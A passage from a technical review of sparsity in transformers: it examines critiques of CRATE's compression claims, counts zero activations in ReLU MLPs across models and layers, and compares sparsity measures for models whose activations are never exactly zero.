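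To see whether this happens in practice, Hu and colleagues stacked 12 attention steps with no sparse-coding blocks in between. They used 196 random Gaussian tokens at width 384 and gave each layer six heads with orthonormal subspaces. Both the step size and $\beta$ were 1. They computed $R^c$ just before and just after each step against the same subspaces, which avoids the shifting reference that complicates the original profiles. $R^c$ was higher after the step in every layer, and it generally kept rising with depth. They then repeated the test with four other updates:

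| Function whose gradient the step descends | Its slope in $s$ | Effect of a small step on $s$ | $R^c$ over the 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ log(1 + s), the exact rate | 1/(2 + 2s) | Lowers it | Fell |
| s/2 | 1/2 | Lowers it | Fell |
| s/2 − s²/4 | (1 − s)/2 | Lowers it below 1, raises it above 1 | Rose |
| −s²/4 | −s/2 | Raises it | Rose |
| −s²/4, with the softmax (as in CRATE) | No simple formula | Usually raises it | Rose |

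$R^c$ also rose when the update kept both terms, so dropping the first-order term is not the only problem. The plotted rates start at roughly 1,000 nats, spread over 384 directions (six heads of 64), which puts a typical $s$ well above 100, too large for the expansion to be useful. A coarser precision $\varepsilon$ would make $s$ small, and the two-term step would then compress, but the second-order term alone acts to increase $R^c$ at any precision.

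This test is narrow because it uses random tokens and untrained subspaces and omits the ReLU. It also uses the attention operator as derived, while the network Yu and colleagues trained has a free output matrix $W$ that could learn to reverse the sign.

### The missing shrinking factor

Yu and colleagues avoid this mistake in the original derivation, where they keep the first-order term as the shrinking factor $1 - \kappa\beta$ on the incoming tokens. They drop it only in the layer they build, which is why, in the earlier example of two identical tokens, the exact gradient step lowered $R^c$ and the simplified step raised it.

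None of the five updates that Hu and colleagues tried combines the softmax with the shrinking factor, so their experiment is evidence against the simplified layer but doesn't test the derived one. At their settings ($\kappa = \beta = 1$), however, the factor equals zero, so restoring it would make the layer discard its input and pass on only the attention output.

Yu and colleagues also describe each part of CRATE as arguably the simplest possible choice, which others can replace with any part that plays the same role. On that view, a faulty attention step can be replaced with a better one without abandoning the approach. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but a weaker defence of the claim that CRATE's existing layers are fully interpretable, since that claim depended on each block doing its stated job.

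### Full networks before and after training

Hu and colleagues next trained complete networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small labelled images with 10 and 100 classes. They followed the CRATE-Tiny configuration, with 12 layers, width 384 and six heads. At each layer they computed

$$\lambda\|Z^\ell\|_0 + R^c(Z^\ell; U^\ell) - R(Z^\ell), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

The measure is the sparse rate reduction objective with its sign reversed, so lower is better. In randomly initialized networks, it fell almost steadily over the first 9 layers and rose over the last 3. During training, its value increased at every layer, with a rare exception in the last few layers of one variant.

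The networks therefore scored best on their own objective before training. Hu and colleagues suggest that an untrained network compresses too much and discards useful information, and that the measure rises during training as the network recovers some of it. They did not test this explanation, but either way, a low value does not guarantee a useful representation.

If attention raises $R^c$, something else must cause its fall with depth. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the ReLU in the sparse-coding block does some of the compressing. It could do so without any learning. Suppose the coordinates entering the ReLU are independent and normally distributed around zero. The ReLU zeroes half of them and removes half of the total squared length. The remaining coordinates are all positive, so every token now leans in the same direction, which holds about 32% of the remaining squared length. These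 effects lower $R^c$, but they also lower the overall rate $R$, so the net effect on $R^c - R$ is unclear.

The count of nonzero entries may also dominate the combined measure. If the networks cut each CIFAR image into 196 patches, as in the attention-only test, the token matrix has about 75,000 entries. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a matrix with half its entries nonzero adds about 3,760 to the measure, and the plotted values for CIFAR-10 run from roughly 2,200 to 3,800. A drop in the nonzero share from 50% to 40% would lower the measure by about 750, enough to outweigh a sizable increase in $R^c$. Hu and colleagues plot only the total, and separate plots of the three terms would be needed to show how much of the fall comes from compression.

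### The conflict with the original report

The original report found the opposite effect of training, but the two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Model compared over training | CRATE-Small or CRATE-Base | CRATE-Tiny configuration |
| Quantity | $R^c$ and nonzero share, separately | One sum, which also subtracts $R$ |
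| Where in the layer | $R^c$ after attention, nonzero share after sparse coding | All terms after sparse coding |
| Untrained network | Layers do little to improve either term | Sum improves until about layer 9 |
| Effect of training | Layers improve both terms much more | Sum gets worse at almost every layer |

No experiment has changed these differences one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. The combined measure is a strong candidate because it includes $R$, which the original profiles leave out. Training that lowered $R$ would worsen the sum even if $R^c$ and the nonzero share stayed the same. Where $R^c$ is measured also matters, since Yu and colleagues measure it on one side of the ReLU and Hu and colleagues on the other.

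Part of the conflict may also be only apparent, because training can raise a measure at every layer and still make it fall more steeply with depth. Suppose a measure for which lower is better falls from 10 to 8 across an untrained network and from 20 to 12 across a trained one. Training has made the measure worse at both ends, but the layers now reduce it by 8 instead of 2. Hu and colleagues emphasize how high the values are, while Yu and colleagues emphasize how they change across layers.

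### Three variants of the attention step

Hu and colleagues compared the trained CRATE with three variants that change only the attention step. CRATE-C (for "conceptual") uses the operator as derived, with the subspace matrices $[U_1, \dots, U_K]$ as the output matrix. CRATE-N (for "negative") subtracts the attention output instead of adding it, to test whether a step that should actually lower $R^c$ improves the network. CRATE-T (for "transpose") keeps the plus sign but transposes the output matrix, to test whether CRATE needs the extra learned matrix $W$ to perform well. Two further controls replace the output matrix, one with a fixed random matrix and the other with the identity matrix.

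| Model | Attention step | Parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | Added, output matrix $U$ | 3.94M | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| CRATE-N | Subtracted, output matrix $U$ | 3.94M | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| CRATE-T | Added, output matrix $U^\top$ | 3.94M | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| CRATE | Added, learned matrix $W$ | 5.71M | 86.67% | 62.40% |
| Fixed random matrix | Added | 3.94M | 80.73% | Not reported |
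| Identity matrix | Added | 3.94M | 83.18% | Not reported |

Reversing the sign gains 4.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.71 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that following the objective more faithfully helps, but almost any change to CRATE-C improves it, so the gain from CRATE-N may have little to do with compression. In the controls, a fixed random output matrix does nearly as well as CRATE-N on CIFAR-10, and the identity matrix does better, although neither can be justified as a gradient step on $R^c$. CRATE-T, which is not derived from the objective either, beats them all at the same parameter count.

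The depth profiles don't distinguish the variants either. All four models show the same general pattern at initialization, whether they add or subtract the attention output, so a falling curve is not evidence that the attention step compresses.

### Sparse rate reduction as a predictor of generalization

Hu and colleagues asked whether networks with a lower sparse rate reduction measure, averaged over layers, have a smaller generalization gap. This gap is the validation loss minus the training loss, so a large gap means that a network does much worse on new images than on its training images.

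They trained 64 models on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, each until its training loss reached 0.01. The models covered every combination of two batch sizes, two learning rates, two widths, two dropout settings (dropout randomly switches off units during training) and the four versions of CRATE. They then computed Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ between the measure and the gap. This is the share of model pairs where the two orderings agree minus the share where they disagree, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

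At width 384, sparse rate reduction had the highest overall correlation of the 23 measures tested, at 0.445, which means the two orderings agree on about 72% of pairs if there are no ties. The inverse of the margin (how clearly a network prefers the right class) came second at 0.415. At width 768, sparse rate reduction had a correlation of 0.407, ahead of 0.337 for a measure of flatness (how much one can disturb the weights before the loss rises). Hu and colleagues report the two widths separately because the correlations are more prominent that way.

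The ranking among measures is fragile. With 32 unrelated models, $\tau$ would typically differ from zero by about 0.12 by chance, so 0.445 is probably a real association, but a lead of 0.03 over the margin means little. The study has no error bars. A second coefficient, which averages comparisons that change one hyperparameter at a time, puts sparse rate reduction first at width 384 (0.362) but behind flatness at width 768 (0.313 against 0.409). Hu and colleagues also trained the models with layer normalization but removed it when they evaluated the measures, so the measured vectors may not be the ones the trained networks use.

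Hu and colleagues treat a high coefficient as evidence of a causal relationship, but the hyperparameters affect both the measure and the gap, so the two could correlate without one causing the other. At width 384, the strongest correlation, 0.714, comes from changing the model type. Switching from CRATE-C to CRATE also adds 1.77 million parameters and changes what the attention block can express, and either could change the gap independently of the coding rate. Changing one hyperparameter at a time separates the effects of different hyperparameters, but it does not separate the measure's effect from the other effects of the same change. The correlation does support using the measure to predict the gap within the CRATE family and on this dataset.

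This result is compatible with the finding that training raises the measure, because it concerns differences between models with the same training loss, not changes in a single model as it learns.

Using the measure as a training penalty tests causation more directly. Hu and colleagues added it to the loss with a weight of 0.001, the best of five values they tried, and applied it only to the last layer to save computation. CRATE's accuracy rose from 86.67% to 86.79% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.40% to 62.52% on CIFAR-100. CRATE-C gained the most, 0.74 and 1.13 points, while CRATE-T gained 0.03 and 0.10.

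All eight changes are improvements, but most are tiny. CRATE's gain on CIFAR-10 is 12 of the 10,000 test images, which can't be distinguished from variation between random initializations without repeated runs. The choice of layer also matters. Of the six layers penalized one at a time on CIFAR-10, only layers 2 and 12 improved accuracy in all four models. Penalizing a random layer at each step lowered accuracy in all four, and CRATE fell to 85.36%. If a lower measure reliably caused better generalization, the benefit should not depend this much on where the penalty is applied.

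Hu and colleagues note that these results do not extend easily to ordinary transformers, whose heads have no single subspace in which to compute $R^c$.

### Later designs

CRATE's designers do not appear to have published a direct reply to the critique. A version of CRATE for text, published shortly before the critique in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), uses a weighted combination of the incoming tokens and the attention output that keeps the shrinking factor. *Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) replaces the attention step with one derived from a different formulation of rate reduction. The stated reason for the change is the amount of computation needed to compare every pair of tokens, not the sign.

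An independent group, Wen, Huang and Li (2025), addressed the problem more directly in *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention*. Their attention block moves a small set of representative tokens and passes those movements on to all the others. They acknowledge the sign inversion and let the network learn a step size of either sign, so each layer can compress or decompress. This avoids building in the wrong direction but gives up the guarantee that a layer compresses, which was the original attraction of the design.

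Wen and colleagues trained their models on ImageNet-1K and measured $R^c$ layer by layer. In nearly all of them, the second half of the network compressed consistently, while early layers decompressed. They call the early decompression a "known unknown" that needs further study. Models with a lower $R^c$ in the last layer also classified images more accurately. That relation disappeared when they scaled every token to unit length before measuring, so the compression associated with accuracy comes at least partly from shorter token vectors.

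## Counting zeros in the MLPs of ReLU transformers

In an ordinary ReLU transformer, unlike in CRATE, the zeros to count are those among the MLP's hidden activations. Each hidden unit $i$ has a vector of input weights $k_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{in}}$) and a vector of output weights $v_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{out}}$). For a token whose normalized vector is $x$, and leaving out constant terms, the block computes

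$$a_i = \max(0,\ k_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) defines a unit as active if $a_i$ is greater than zero. The nonzero share is the fraction of a layer's units that are active, averaged over tokens.

ReLU sets every negative input to exactly zero, so counting zeros requires no cutoff for "almost zero". A unit at zero adds nothing to the block's output, so a computer could skip it for that token without changing the result. Most current language models use other activation functions and, according to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), have no component that explicitly produces zeros.

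### The profile in T5 and ViT

Li and colleagues studied the language model T5 and the image classifier ViT. T5 has an encoder, which reads a text, and a decoder, which writes one. Li and colleagues trained T5 to fill in missing stretches of web text, and ViT to classify the 14 million pictures of ImageNet-21k. ViT normally uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so they replaced it with ReLU, which lowered accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%. The Base version of each model has 3,072 hidden units per MLP. ViT-Base has 12 layers, and T5-Base has 12 in the encoder and 12 in the decoder.

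Before training, about half of the hidden activations are nonzero, because random weights give positive and negative inputs about equally often. After training, the average in T5-Base is 2.7%, or about 83 units per token. The sparsest layer has 1.1% (34 units) and the densest 12.0% (369 units). The paper's abstract gives an average of 3.0% for T5-Base and 6.3% for ViT. The training objective does not reward zeros. The percentage of nonzero activations is nearly the same on text the model had not seen in training, and a ViT trained on a tenth as many images is about as sparse.

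In all the models that Li and colleagues plotted, the first few and last few layers tend to be denser than the layers between them, so sparsity rises with depth at first and then falls. CRATE's trend also reverses, but only in the last layer.

A model may not need all of its nonzero activations. Li and colleagues also trained versions of ViT that keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. With $k = 128$, about 4% of the units, accuracy on ImageNet-1k was 74.83%, against 74.85% without the limit. The limited model was also more robust to wrong training labels. With 80% of them wrong, it reached 30.80%, against 25.35% for the ordinary model. The share of nonzero activations is therefore an upper limit on the share of units that matter for a token.

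### Use per token, per sequence and per batch

An average over tokens doesn't show whether different tokens use the same units. For example, suppose two layers have ten units each and process five tokens. In the first layer, the same two units fire for every token. In the second, each token activates a different single unit. The second layer is sparser per token (10% of units active, against 20%), but it uses five units over the five tokens, while the first layer uses only two.

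Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, found this kind of reversal in a real model. They trained a six-layer GPT-style transformer with 32,768 hidden units in each MLP on web text. For each layer, they counted the units active for a single token, those active at least once in a 512-token sequence, and those active at least once in a batch of 16 such sequences (8,192 tokens). The last column below is the first count divided by the third.

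| Layer | Per token | Per sequence | Per batch | Per token, as a share of the units used in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first) | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 3.0% |
| 6 (last) | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 3.1% |

Ranked from fewest units used to most, the layers are 5, 6, 1, 4, 2, 3 per token and 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6 per batch. The last layer is the second sparsest per token but the densest per batch. Wild and Anderson report a correlation of −0.15 between the two measures, which is too weak to mean much with six layers. Without the first layer, the table's figures have a correlation of about −0.87, so in layers 2 to 6, those that use fewer units per token tend to use more over a batch.

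Whether sparsity rises with depth also depends on the denominator. As a share of all units, the number that fire per token goes up and then down, with no overall trend through the first four layers. As a share of the units that fire at least once in the batch, it drops from 31% in the first layer to around 9% in the next three and 3% in the last two, which is close to a steady increase in sparsity. The two measures differ because most of the first layer's units never fire in the batch. Counting them makes the layer look sparse, even though it uses its remaining units more heavily than later layers do.

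The per-token figures also differ from those of Li and colleagues, who found the middle layers sparsest. Here, layers 2 to 4 are the densest. The models differ in architecture, training task, depth and width (Wild and Anderson's layers have more than ten times as many hidden units as T5-Base's), and no one has varied these one at a time. With only six layers, it's also unclear which count as the "first few" and which as the middle. Both studies found that trained ReLU transformers use only a few percent of their units per token, but the results don't support a common pattern of sparsity across depth.

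### How often each unit fires

Only 58% of the units in the last layer fire at least once in 512 tokens. If every unit fired independently for 3% of tokens, practically all of them would, so some units must fire far more often than others, or in bursts within particular texts.

Wild and Anderson took the units that fire at least once in a sequence and counted how many of its tokens each one fires for. The median unit fires for 13.5% of the tokens in the first layer, or about 69 of 512, and for 0.5% in the fifth layer, or two or three tokens. The tenth of units that fire most often do so for at least 94.6% of tokens in the first layer and at least 3.7%, about 19 tokens, in the fifth.

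Wild and Anderson propose that early layers use a small set of units for nearly every token and convey information through the size of each activation. They think later layers use a large set of units that work more like switches, with the information in which units are on. The firing frequencies fit this account but don't establish it, because they measure only whether a unit fires, not how strongly. A late unit that fires for three tokens could still take three very different values. A histogram of the nonzero activations in each layer would test the idea more directly.

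T5 is uneven in the same way, but less extremely. Li and colleagues measured how often each unit in its first encoder layer fired over 409,600 tokens. A few units fired on about half of the tokens, while about 93.5% fired on less than a tenth.

### Units that never fire

A unit that outputs zero for every token in a dataset is called dead. ReLU can keep a unit dead because the function is flat wherever its output is zero. Small changes in the unit's input then leave its output unchanged, so training has no gradient with which to adjust the unit's input weights. A rarely active unit, by contrast, still contributes to the output when it fires, and training can still adjust its input weights on those tokens.

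A finite test can mistake rarely active units for dead ones. The least active unit in T5's first encoder layer fired for about 0.001% of tokens, roughly 4 out of 409,600. If those firings were spread at random, the unit would not fire at all in about 92% of batches of 8,192 tokens. But Li and colleagues found no dead units in that layer, and 99% of its units fired for more than 1% of tokens, often enough to appear in almost any batch. Sampling therefore can't explain why T5 uses nearly all of its first layer's units while Wild and Anderson's model uses 13.3%.

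Wild and Anderson also tested whether units that are inactive in one batch still matter. At step 50,000 of a million-step training run, they took the roughly 30% of units that were inactive in the current batch and forced them to zero for the rest of training. Accuracy did not differ measurably from that of an unrestricted run. When they removed the same fraction of units at random, performance collapsed. So by that point the model did not need the inactive units, even if a few would have fired on other text.

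Early in training, silence is less permanent:

| Layer | Used in the first training batch | Came into use during training | Fell out of use | Used at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first) | 97.0% | 0.05% | 83.8% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 1.7% | 15.6% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 2.6% | 22.5% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 86.1% |
| 6 (last) | 87.5% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 95.6% |

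In the last layer, nearly all the units that started out silent later became active. A unit's input weights can't change while it is silent, but changes in the layers below can shift its inputs into the range where it fires.

In the first column, which shows an almost untrained model, the share of units used per batch falls with every layer. Training largely reverses this order. The early trend probably reflects tokens becoming more similar with depth. In the last layer, 12.5% of units were silent for all 8,192 tokens, and the chance of this would be negligible if the vectors reaching a unit pointed in unrelated directions. This suggests that the vectors already had a large component in common, enough to make the input to some units negative for every token.

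### Dead units in OPT

OPT is a family of openly released language models that use ReLU. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis counted the dead units in each layer of OPT models. According to the summary in Singh and Sajjad's *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), over 70% of the units in some layers are dead, and larger models have more dead units. Wild and Anderson add that these dead units are mostly in early layers.

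Singh and Sajjad counted dead units in only the first, middle and last layers of OPT-6.7B, treating a unit as dead if it was exactly zero throughout the dataset. The shares were 23.35%, 0.24% and 0.14%. Storing the weights at lower precision hardly changed them. With 4-bit weights, the first layer's share was 23.43%. Three layers are too few to show whether the share falls gradually or drops within a layer or two, and they may not include the layer where it is highest.

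OPT-6.7B and the six-layer model both have most of their dead units near the input, but these make up 23% of the first layer in OPT-6.7B and 87% in the six-layer model. Part of the gap may come from the amount of text each study used, since Singh and Sajjad used thousands of examples and Wild and Anderson used a single batch. The share also varies between training runs. In another run at what Wild and Anderson call their standard setting, the first layer ended up using 22.7% of its units instead of 13.3%.

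To test whether dead units could be left out from the start, Wild and Anderson trained a second model in which each layer had only as many units as the first model had ended up using. The first layer went from 32,768 units to 7,455. If it had needed all of those, it should have used nearly all of them again, but it used only 1,364 (18.2%). The other layers also used about the same fraction of their units as before, and the new model performed substantially worse. Wild and Anderson suggest that only a certain fraction of randomly initialized units is suitable for what each layer learns, so a smaller layer starts with fewer suitable ones. This would explain why removing dead units is harmless once training has selected the useful ones but hurts performance if done at the start.

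### Wider and deeper models

Wider MLPs have a smaller percentage of active units. When Li and colleagues varied the number of hidden units in T5 and kept everything else fixed, the wider models had a lower percentage of active units but more of them in total. Wild and Anderson found the same drop in percentage across widths of 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768, both per token and per batch. They suggest that a model needs some minimum number of units to perform well and that each unit beyond that minimum is less useful.

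*Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (Ren and Liu, 2025) studied the effect of size in a setting small enough to test every possible input. The inputs were sequences of five characters from a five-character alphabet, which gives 3,125 possible sequences and 15,625 tokens. The transformers had eight layers and a residual stream with a width from 8 to 64. Each MLP had four times as many hidden units as the width of the residual stream.

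At width 8, each sequence activated more than 40% of the units on average, while at width 64 it activated about 15%. The number of active units per layer still rose, as it did in T5, from roughly 13 of 32 to 38 of 256. Nearly 10% of the units in the widest model never fired for any input. These units are certainly dead, because the test covered all 3,125 possible sequences, only 80 of which could occur in the training data. Ren and Liu report these shares for whole models, so they don't show how sparsity varies with depth.

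The effect of the number of layers is less certain. Li and colleagues found that in many middle layers of a 32-layer T5, fewer than 1% of activations were nonzero. No layer of their shallower models was that sparse, but they call deeper models only "arguably" sparser. Wild and Anderson compared models of 6, 10 and 14 layers and found no clear trend in sparsity per token. The deeper models tended to use more of their units per batch, though the seventh layer of the 14-layer model used very few, much like a first layer. Both results could be right if the effect appears only in models much deeper than 14 layers.

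Recent counts in larger models mostly give averages over layers. *BitSparse* (2026) reports on two models that use squared ReLU, which is zero for the same inputs as ReLU. In Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that combines attention and MLP blocks with Mamba blocks, 7.27% of the hidden activations are nonzero on average, and the densest of 256 test batches had 8.24%. In a 162-million-parameter transformer, the nonzero share fell from about 50% to 18% during training. Nemotron-H-8B is far larger than T5-Base but has a higher nonzero share, so the tendency for larger models to be sparser holds within a family of similar models but not across different families.

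A training penalty can lower the share much further. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to billions of parameters in which a second set of values multiplies the ReLU output. They added a penalty on the average absolute size of the hidden activations, which left fewer than 1% of them nonzero with a negligible effect on performance. The number of active units varies widely between tokens, and the maximum is often orders of magnitude above the mean. Because the penalty directly pushes activations toward zero, we can't tell from these models how much sparsity ordinary training would produce.

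### Why training produces zeros

Li and colleagues tested three possible explanations for the sparsity that appears without a penalty. It might arise because the labels sort the data into an orderly structure, because real images and text vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels or words would allow, or because the model has more capacity than it needs to fit its training data. For each explanation, they removed the supposed cause and retrained ViT. The table compares the results with ordinary training on ImageNet-21k.

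| Training data | Early layers | Later layers | Nonzero share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, all labels random | First five sparser | Last seven denser | Below 10% in every layer |
| Images of random pixels | First four sparser | Last few denser | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels and random labels, never repeated | First four sparser | Layers 5 to 8 considerably denser | About 10% to 20% in layers 5 to 8 |

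All of these shares are well below the initial 50%, so none of the three explanations is sufficient on its own. With meaningful data, ViT's early layers are denser and its later layers sparser than with random data. Structure in the data therefore shifts sparsity towards the later layers, though sparsity also appears without it. As the share of random labels rose to 70%, the percentage of active units decreased, and the split between early and late layers appeared only at 100%, so the effect isn't proportional to the amount of noise.

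Li and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the way training begins. Their argument concerns a ReLU layer whose activations $a_i$ go straight to the output through random vectors $v_i$. With squared error and a target $y$, the loss is

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_j a_j v_j - y\Big\|^2$$

and its slope with respect to an active unit is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i} = a_i\|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j\, v_i\cdot v_j - v_i \cdot y$$

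Before training, the output vectors are random with mean zero and unrelated to one another or to the target. The last two terms therefore average to zero, leaving $a_i\,\mathbb{E}\|v_i\|^2$, which is positive. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, it tends to shrink the activation of every active unit. A random output vector is as likely to point towards the target as away from it, but its length always adds to the error. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss that language models and classifiers normally use.

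The theorem covers only the start of training, because the output vectors soon depend on the targets. It also explains shrinking activations better than exact zeros. For squared error, the average push is proportional to $a_i$, so it fades as the activation approaches zero. An exact zero requires the unit's input to fall to zero or below. A weight update made for one token could cause this for another, since all tokens share the same input weights. The argument treats everything before the final ReLU layer as a single function, so it doesn't predict how sparsity should vary with depth.

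Two observations fit the idea that the beginning of training is decisive. In T5, the nonzero share falls early and then stays fairly stable. *ProSparse* (2024) started from trained models with 7 billion parameters, replaced their activation function with ReLU, and found that further training increased sparsity only with an added penalty on the activations. These models no longer had random output vectors, so the theorem would not predict a further drop in the nonzero share.

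A common view is that units die by accident, when an unusual batch produces a large update that pushes a unit's inputs below zero for good. Wild and Anderson doubt this because few units fell out of use in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and many did so afterwards. Their own comparison of learning rates weakens the objection, because larger updates went along with more unit death up to a peak rate of 0.003. The first layer kept 37.4% of its units in use at a peak rate of 0.001, 24.8% at 0.002 and 13.3% at 0.003. The trend did not continue at 0.005, where 19.9% remained in use.

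Ren and Liu saw the share of dead units rise in jumps. In their widest model, the jumps coincided with brief spikes in the training loss. Both appeared with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, but not with SGD with momentum, which doesn't rescale updates weight by weight. Both became more severe in a variant that relied almost entirely on Adam's rescaling. Ren and Liu conclude that the rescaling plays a crucial role.

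In their comparison, SGD used the same learning rate as Adam, 0.001, but without Adam's rescaling of updates, so the result may be due to smaller changes in the weights. The result also applies to dead units rather than to sparsity in general, since Li and colleagues found that the nonzero share falls with several optimizers.

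## Measuring sparsity when no activation is exactly zero

A count of zeros is informative only if the activation function produces zeros. The usual choices in current language models are SiLU and GELU:

$$\text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Both functions resemble ReLU for large positive inputs and approach zero for very negative ones, but they are exactly zero only at $z = 0$ or when the computer rounds a tiny value to zero. An input of −1 gives −0.27 with SiLU and −0.16 with GELU. For an input of −5, SiLU still gives −0.033.

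Most of these models also use a gated MLP, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry before the output matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \big(g(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{out}}$$

Each hidden activation in a gated MLP is the product of a gate value and an up-projection value, so it is exactly zero only if one of them is. A small gate value doesn't guarantee a small product. A gate of −0.033 multiplied by an up-projection of 10 gives −0.33, which is larger in magnitude than a gate of 0.2 multiplied by 1. A sparsity figure for a gated MLP could refer to its input $x$, the gate vector, the up-projection or the hidden activations, and sparsity can differ a lot among the four.

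### Substitutes for counting zeros

The simplest substitute is a magnitude threshold, which treats every entry below a fixed size as zero. The result depends on the scale of the entries. Muhtar and colleagues use such a count for attention weights, and they treat longer inputs as a source of sparsity. But a token's attention weights sum to one, so they shrink on average as the text gets longer. With a cutoff of 0.01, attention spread evenly over 50 tokens (0.02 each) has a sparsity of 0%, while attention spread evenly over 200 tokens (0.005 each) has a sparsity of 100%, although an even spread is the opposite of sparse. They count small model weights in the same way, so a training penalty that shrank all weights by the same factor would also raise that count.

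The other common measures don't change when every entry doubles. The top-p rule sorts the entries of a vector by absolute size and keeps the largest until they make up a fraction $p$ of the sum of absolute values. Sparsity is the share of entries left over. Top-k energy works the other way round. It fixes the number of entries, for example the largest 10%, and reports their share of the sum of squares. The Hoyer index compares two ways of measuring the length of a vector $v$ with $n$ entries:

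$$\text{Hoyer}(v) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|v\|_1 / \|v\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The sum of absolute values is $\|v\|_1$, and $\|v\|_2$ is the ordinary length. The index is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same absolute value. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of the distribution of entries are:

$$\text{Kurtosis}(v) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_i - \bar{v})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2\right)^2}$$

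where $\bar{v}$ is the mean entry. Normally distributed entries have a kurtosis of about 3, and a few extreme values push it higher.

These measures can rank the same two vectors in opposite orders. Take a = (1, 1, 0, 0) and b = (10, 1, 1, 1):

| Measure | a | b | Sparser vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact zeros | 50% | 0% | a |
| Entries below 0.5 | 50% | 0% | a |
| Entries dropped by top-p, p = 0.9 | 50% | 25% | a |
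| Entries dropped by top-p, p = 0.75 | 50% | 75% | b |
| Energy in the largest 50% of entries | 100% | 98% | a |
| Energy in the largest 25% of entries | 50% | 97% | b |
| Hoyer index | 0.59 | 0.72 | b |
| Kurtosis | 1.00 | 2.33 | b |

For the top-p rows, the absolute values in b add up to 13. At p = 0.75, the kept entries must add up to at least 9.75, and the entry of 10 is enough by itself. At p = 0.9, they must add up to at least 11.7, which takes three entries. In a, the rule keeps both ones at either value of p.

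The ranking depends on the definition of sparsity. Vector a has two unused units, which is useful for skipping computation. Every unit in vector b is used, but one accounts for nearly all of the vector's length. If an early layer produced a and a later layer produced b, sparsity would fall with depth by one measure and rise by another. Fernando and Guitchounts's finding that the residual stream grows denser over the layers is therefore compatible with a rising Hoyer index.

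Kurtosis subtracts the mean, so the vector (2, 1, 1, 1) has the same kurtosis as b, although its entries are nearly equal and its Hoyer index is only 0.11. High kurtosis means that a few entries lie far from the rest, whether or not the rest are close to zero.

### The choice of axes

All of these measures depend on the choice of axes, as a count of zeros does. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has a Hoyer index of 1, but a rotation can turn it into (½, ½, ½, ½), which has a Hoyer index of 0.

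Like a ReLU MLP, a gated MLP has natural axes because its activation function and its entry-by-entry product both act on each unit separately. The gate, the up-projection and the hidden activations therefore all have meaningful coordinates.

The residual stream has no such axes, and normalization doesn't change that. In a model with RMSNorm, one can first merge each normalization's learned gains into the matrices that read its output. One then multiplies everything that writes to the stream by a rotation $Q$ and every matrix $W$ that reads from it by the reverse rotation $Q^\top$. The stream now holds $hQ$ instead of $h$. RMSNorm divides by a quantity that rotation leaves unchanged, so each block receives

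$$\text{Norm}(hQ)\,Q^\top W = \text{Norm}(h)\,QQ^\top W = \text{Norm}(h)\,W$$

The Hoyer index of the stream can change completely even though every attention weight, hidden activation and prediction stays the same. Layer normalization requires one more step, because subtracting the mean of the coordinates singles out a direction. The step is to move that subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream.

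A random rotation is a useful baseline. In a wide model, it makes the coordinates of a vector approximately normal, with a Hoyer index of about 0.20 and a kurtosis of about 3. The largest 5% of coordinates then hold about 28% of the energy, and the largest 10% hold about 44%. Activations with values near these show no special alignment with the axes.

A single coordinate can move the measures far from this baseline. Suppose a vector has 3,584 coordinates, the width of Qwen2.5-7B, where all but one are normally distributed and the last is 60 times the standard deviation of the others. This outlier raises the Hoyer index from 0.21 to 0.43 and the share of energy in the largest 10% of coordinates from 44% to 72%, even though the other 3,583 coordinates are no sparser than before.

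### Critical sparsity and model size

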